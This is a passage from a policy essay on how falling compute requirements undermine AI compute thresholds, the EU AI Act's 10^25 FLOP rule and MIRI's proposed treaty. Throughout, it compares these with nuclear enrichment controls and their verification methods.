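These estimates are not fully independent. Anson Ho worked on three of them, MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and Tadepalli drew on earlier estimates. Estimates that agree can also measure different things. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, this is true of three well-known estimates of roughly threefold improvement a year. One of them concerns the cost of running models, and the post attributes most of that saving to small models that learned from larger ones.

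For finding a hidden training run, the rate of catching up matters most, because a secret project would probably try to copy a known capability and could use any public model or method. MIRI's measure is the closest to this rate, although it probably overstates the speed. A rate of 3 is a cautious choice, 6 or 10 is plausible, and 60 is hard to believe for several years in a row.

### From 3,200 chips to fifteen

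The table shows what the 10^25 FLOP run would require after three years at three of these rates, assuming the same chips and the same 90 days.

| Yearly reduction | Reduction after three years | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,200 | 4,500 kW |
| 3 times | 27 | 120 | 170 kW |
| 6 times | 216 | 15 | 21 kW |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 3 | 4.5 kW |

If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the training run would draw a little less power than the older 1,000-machine centrifuge plant that Habib modelled. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the run would draw about twice as much power as Snyder's laser plant. Fifteen chips would fit in a cupboard, and a buyer could collect them in small orders that no supplier would find odd.

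The uranium industry took decades to cut the electricity needed for enrichment 48-fold by replacing diffusion with centrifuges. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, it will drop by the same factor in about three and a half years. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), rules based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

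Higher rates soon give results that are hard to believe. If the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 each year, then after three years one chip could do the whole run in 71 days. At a factor of 60, the run would take about 32 hours. This is a reason to doubt that such rates can last, even if they are correct for 2023 to 2025.

The table leaves out better chips, which would reduce the numbers further. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. This is a modest addition to the threefold yearly saving from better methods alone.

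### Why a small run may fall short

The table assumes that each year's new methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier estimate was that new methods had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 per year. At small scales, their experiments and a survey of other research could account for a factor of less than 100, or at most about 1.5 per year.

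They attribute the gap mainly to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. Transformers compare many tokens at once. In the experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM to reach a modest result and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. This advantage grew with the size of the run, so some of what looked like steady invention may have come from using transformers in larger runs.

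This affects the table because the run shrinks every year. In the first year, new methods cut it from 10^25 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^24. Methods in the second and third years each have to cut the remaining compute by another two-thirds. If new methods help less at smaller scales, each year's percentage cut will be smaller than the last. If the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the 3,200 chips would fall to about 950 in three years.

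However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the team extrapolated the results to 10^23. A run between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP might behave differently. The team also left out post-training and relied on other people's figures for the effect of better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than a method that needs ever larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the role of such methods only "weak evidence" that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

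A secret project might also lack the best methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Commercial secrecy slows the spread of AI methods, as classification may have done for SILEX. But companies benefit from secrecy only while a method gives them an advantage, and employees take what they know to new jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published some of its efficiency methods, which a secret project could use.

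Enriching uranium takes a minimum amount of feed, whatever machine is used. Training a model may also take a minimum amount of computing, but none of the estimates of algorithmic efficiency includes one, and their curves continue downwards.

### Who reaches a capability first

Better methods help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which reaching a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more people can do it. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model. If everyone can use the new methods, a company with a thousand times as much compute as a university keeps that advantage and will usually reach the next capability first.

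They illustrate this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, all trying to reach a new "Capability X". At first none of them can. As methods and chips improve, the large company gets there first, then the medium-sized company, and later the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that the others cannot afford.

A developer that has a hundredth of the leader's compute and never gets more can match the leader's present model after about 4.2 years if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, after 2.6 years if the factor is 6, and after 1.7 years if it is 16. Governments could use that time to test the leader's model and prepare for many people having the same capability. How much warning they get depends largely on which estimate is right.

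The leader's advantage does not help with some tasks, because performance above a certain level has no practical use. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger model now gains almost nothing on that task. Enrichment for weapons has a similar limit. Once a state has enough uranium enriched to about 90 percent, enriching it further adds little. A rival with better centrifuges can make more bombs, but the extra bombs do not protect it from a state that has one.

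Whether AI resembles that case depends on the type of danger. Pilz and colleagues think leading companies could use their better models to find security holes in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. Biology may be different, because a strong model may not find a cure for a biological agent that someone designed with a weaker one, and the performance effect would then give warning but not protection.

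Some dangerous models may also need little compute. DeepMind's protein-prediction model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3 from the same period. The authors expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but a specialised biological model could be an exception that counting chips would not detect.

### Copying instead of training

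The model of access and performance assumes at first that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, a small developer can often start from someone else's work, for example through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

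Distillation, which trains a model to imitate an existing one, resembles feeding an enrichment plant reactor fuel instead of natural uranium, because someone else has already done most of the work. Diverted fuel should leave a shortfall in a state's nuclear material accounts, whereas imitating a model takes nothing from its owner. The owner may notice an unusual number of requests, but only if the developer has to query the model through the owner's service.

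A company can also publish a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and then anyone with suitable equipment can use or modify the model without training it from scratch. A state or a criminal group might steal unpublished parameters. In either case, regulators may have supervised the original large training run, but nobody can recall the copies.

Open models (models with published parameters) can follow the leaders closely. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this easier to explain if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of other companies' models. It is uncertain how far open models generally lag, and benchmarks may understate the gap in ordinary use.

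Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, explains why smaller companies still find it hard to overtake the leaders. If a method helps both equally, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Having less compute can make smaller companies more inventive, since they risk less on an experiment than a company with a much larger run would. But the leaders can adopt the methods that smaller companies publish.

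### Better models from smaller runs

A frontier developer can also improve its model while using less training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model (summarized in Epoch AI's list *AI software progress*).

GPT-5 was nevertheless the stronger model. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. With their average slope of 0.168, closing that gap by compute alone would have taken

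exp((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) ≈ 28

times as much training compute. This is only a rough figure, since the slope comes from Llama models, but it shows how far a ranking by training compute can differ from a ranking by capability.

Reasoning models do more computing for each answer, which improves their results on hard problems without adding to the size of the training run. A regulator who counts only training FLOP misses this extra computing, which is also much harder to trace because it takes place in many small pieces wherever people use the model. But a group that secretly trains a small model and makes up for its weakness by running it longer would need more chips, which are what outsiders have the best chance of noticing.

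Epoch AI did not expect GPT-5 to start a trend towards smaller training runs, and wrote that GPT-6 "probably won't" use less compute. Compute for the largest models has grown about 5 times a year. If that continued to 2030, the largest runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Better chips would have to supply part of that increase, because without them a run 3,000 times the size of the 10^26 FLOP example would draw 135,000 megawatts. Even with much better chips, the largest runs would need huge data centres, while reproducing older capabilities could take less and less equipment.

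## Compute limits in AI agreements that are meant to survive algorithmic progress

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty or prohibition applies to an AI model. Lawmakers chose compute because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders have some chance of checking it. Drafters know that a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year as methods improve. They have suggested lowering the threshold over time, acting on what models can do in tests, controlling the chips, and restricting the spread of methods. Governments have tried a version of each on uranium enrichment.

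### What a threshold can do

According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as an initial filter for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can be crude as long as someone examines the models it catches, but the level of the threshold still matters. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on Heim and Koessler, a threshold at the level of the best models may catch some models only when they are already dangerous. A lower threshold is more cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

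The same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against thresholds fixed in law because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of them as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also stay under a threshold by distilling a larger model, letting a small one compute for longer, or adjusting an existing model. Adjusting a model usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute of its original training.

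Heim has since conceded part of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues recommended using thresholds only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought tracking a fixed level of capability would become too difficult as methods improved. Such a threshold can warn governments when a new capability first appears in the largest models, but it does nothing about a group that reaches the same capability three years later with a small fraction of the compute.

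### Europe's number

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

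The law allows for falling compute requirements in two ways. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so a dangerous model can still fall under the strict rules if the Commission knows about it.

It is less clear which way the threshold should move. Erben and colleagues see better methods as a reason to lower it, and the limited number of assessors and society's growing ability to cope with AI as reasons to raise it. They recommended 10^26. France and Germany have also pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on their companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex. Even a threshold of 10^26 may soon cover too many models to manage. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median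 forecast of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25.

Erben and colleagues also suggested tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. This would limit the number of regulated models. But the threshold would rise with the largest runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three or more each year. The ratio of the threshold to the compute needed would therefore grow at least fifteenfold a year.

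LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The July amendments to the Act left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Lawmakers gave the Commission the power to change the threshold with algorithmic progress in mind. Such progress would call for a lower threshold, but most of the pressure on the Commission is to raise it.

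### A treaty that stops the research

MIRI, the non-profit behind the highest estimate of catch-up progress, has published the most detailed proposal for an international limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI far more capable than humans. They think such AI could cause human extinction and that the halt might have to last decades.

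The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them, so the draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model.

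Owners of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent computing power, would have to move them into declared and monitored sites within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. This cluster limit fits the training limits because 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24. A group outside the monitored sites could therefore train small models but would find a prohibited run impractically slow.

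Better training methods would make this arrangement ineffective. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement starts, at three plausible rates of algorithmic progress.

| Years after the start | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 730 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 243 days | 122 days | 73 days |
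| 2 | 81 days | 20 days | 7 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days | less than 1 day |

At the slowest of these rates, the coalition could keep the two-year delay only by cutting the cluster limit to five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. New methods may help small runs less than large ones, in which case the limit could fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues still conclude that no limit on chips or FLOP can last unless governments also restrict research, and they call that restriction unfortunate but necessary.

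### Lowering the threshold over time

Several proposals would let an international body lower the limit as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give this power to an agency modelled on the IAEA. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

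The arithmetic of a falling threshold is simple. If T₀ is the original threshold and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, the threshold that covers the same capability after t years is

T = T₀ / g^t

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability by some factor g each year. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall after three years to 3.7 × 10^23 if g is 3, or to 10^22 if g is 10, a 37-fold difference. Researchers cannot yet say which value is right. Erben and colleagues note that the experiments needed to measure g are prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could pay for some themselves. Some researchers prefer to set limits in "effective compute", which adjusts FLOP for the quality of the methods, but that adjustment also depends on g.

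A lower threshold would also cover many more people. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover a week of computing on 16 chips, which many universities and small companies could afford. If the trend continued, regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. This is the main objection to relying only on lower thresholds.

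Its nuclear counterpart is a wider duty to declare, such as the Additional Protocol, under which South Korea disclosed its laser experiments, or NTI's proposal to cover more laser work. Such changes add to the kinds of activity that must be declared. Governments have not had to lower the significant quantity of uranium every year as enrichment technology improves, because 25 kg of uranium-235 is equally useful for a bomb whether it comes from a diffusion plant or a laser.

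### Acting on what a model can do

A regulator could ignore FLOP and apply its strictest rules to any model that shows a dangerous ability in testing, such as helping to design a biological weapon. This would catch efficient small models that a compute threshold misses. Scher and colleagues would have preferred such a rule, but chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

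A test therefore comes after the dangerous model exists. By then control is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of only a few, according to *The Closing Window*. Regulators would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Tests can also miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main trigger for a pause, though it recommends using them to decide where to set the compute threshold.

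The other weakness is that a secret developer will not submit its model. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the developer may have hidden part of the training. But an honest developer with better methods would also trigger this check, and faster algorithmic progress would produce more of these false alarms.

Inspectors can take a sample from a uranium plant and measure whether it is 4 percent or 90 percent uranium-235, and the 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium applies however the uranium was enriched. AI researchers have no comparable measure of capability, and their benchmarks soon become too easy, so a legal limit based on test scores would need almost as much revision as one based on FLOP.

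### Counting chips

An agreement can also control chips instead of training runs. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking each new chip from the factory to a declared site and requiring two weeks' notice before anyone moves it. They admit that China's own chip industry makes chips harder to control this way.

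Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is computing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model in their memory and that developers keep records inspectors could use to confirm how they had trained it. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and supply-chain tracking would stop anyone from collecting enough unrecorded chips to avoid the check. MIRI's draft includes a related measure, in which inspectors rerun declared work to check that it matches the declaration. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop built-in monitoring that could withstand a capable government, and they want people on site until then.

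Chip owners would have to reveal commercial or military information to inspectors, some of them from rival governments. Monitoring may also miss chips that owners have already hidden. *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that smuggled chips may leave no financial records to follow.

Export lists are the nuclear equivalent of chip controls. James Acton, in a 2016 chapter on the Carnegie Endowment's website, called the control of dual-use nuclear technology "remarkably successful to date", but thought it was under growing strain and unlikely to improve. According to Kemp's research, basic centrifuge designs need no controlled parts, which explains some of the strain. Chips are easier to control for now because no country can make a competitive one from ordinary industrial parts. But each chip does more useful work as methods improve,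 so the number that can safely go missing shrinks every year.

### Finding a hidden data centre

If some chips go uncounted, outsiders have to find the data center that houses them. The largest data centers, like the old gaseous diffusion plants, use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, enough to show up in an analysis of the power grid. A government could avoid detection through the grid by generating its own electricity, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

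Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These judgements are not based on any published trial, but counts of data centres are consistent with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for analysts to check one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and supermarkets also draw steady power in that lower range, so a modest cluster can't be identified from outside by its power use.

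At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100s drawing 1.3 megawatts would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 would finish it in under four months. A project could therefore break the central rule of MIRI's draft while being small enough that MIRI is unsure anyone would find it. The draft relies much more on chip records and informants than on satellites.

Inspectors could also use suppliers' records to trace the specialised equipment other than chips that data centres need, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Satellite images, including infrared ones, could help when combined with visits to suspect sites, but underwater sites or a well-disguised operation would be hard to detect this way. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks do, and protecting employees who report violations. Anonymous tips may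 be as useful for detecting violations of AI agreements as exiles' information was in Iran.

A group could also spread a training run across many sites, each too small to need a declaration, and link them over the internet. MIRI's draft makes this harder by limiting the memory as well as the speed of unmonitored clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent group might disguise them. An enrichment project can also be divided among buildings, but someone has to move uranium between them.

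### Restricting the spread of methods

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, research on training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. An international office would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would remain unrestricted.

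The coalition would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret programme might attract notice. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to test new methods, so the limits on chips may also slow the discovery of ways around them.

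Governments would have to police a large part of computer science, would lose useful products, and would gain powers over researchers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of abuse because they think uncontrolled AI would concentrate power even more. Verification is also weak for military research, where it matters most. A military that will not let inspectors into its data centres is unlikely to open a classified research programme, and other governments would need to be sure that none existed. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviews with human researchers will reveal much less.

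Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. One secret discovery of that size would shorten a two-year run on 16 H100s to about 100 days, and other governments might have no warning.

Classification is the nuclear counterpart to restricting AI methods, and the draft's commentary cites the US Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. The US government used that law to classify parts of SILEX, but that process was new and came from a single company, which wanted American licences and did not object. AI methods come from many companies and universities in several countries. Restrictions could keep future methods from spreading, but the most important existing ones, such as the transformer, are already public.

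### Where the comparison with uranium fails

No published study seems to compare laser enrichment with AI explicitly, although writers on AI governance often use uranium as a model for controlling chips. Participants in an online argument did make the comparison while discussing how intrusive a long halt to AI progress would have to be. One thought governments could restrict work on AI methods much as they restrict work on cheaper nuclear weapons, without mass surveillance. Another replied that anyone may study and publish most of the science behind laser enrichment, and that the authorities would probably step in only when someone set out to build a system that could enrich kilograms of uranium. The first agreed and thought the same approach would be enough for AI. Ordinary computer science would continue, but a paper announcing a method that doubled training efficiency would prompt a visit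 from officials.

The history of laser enrichment gives this idea some support. Despite decades of open laser research, no known secret programme got further than Iran's unfinished pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad. But that may be due more to the difficulty of the engineering than to official vigilance. A better laser doesn't solve the problems of handling uranium gas, whereas a better training method can be used the same day on existing chips.

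Making a given amount of weapon-grade uranium always takes a minimum amount of feed, so governments could set a limit in tonnes and never revise it for better machines. Nobody has shown that a given AI capability takes a minimum number of FLOP, so a treaty cannot rely on one. This is the most serious difference between the two, because uranium accounting would still work if laser plants became undetectable, while a FLOP limit has no comparable backup.

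Enforcement is even harder because trained models can be copied. A country that hands over a bomb's worth of uranium no longer has it, and inspectors can weigh what they receive. A trained model is a file, and the parameters of the best open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so they fit on a drive the size of a paperback. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Inspectors who arrive late at a secret enrichment plant can still seize the uranium, but after a secret training run they might find only the chips.
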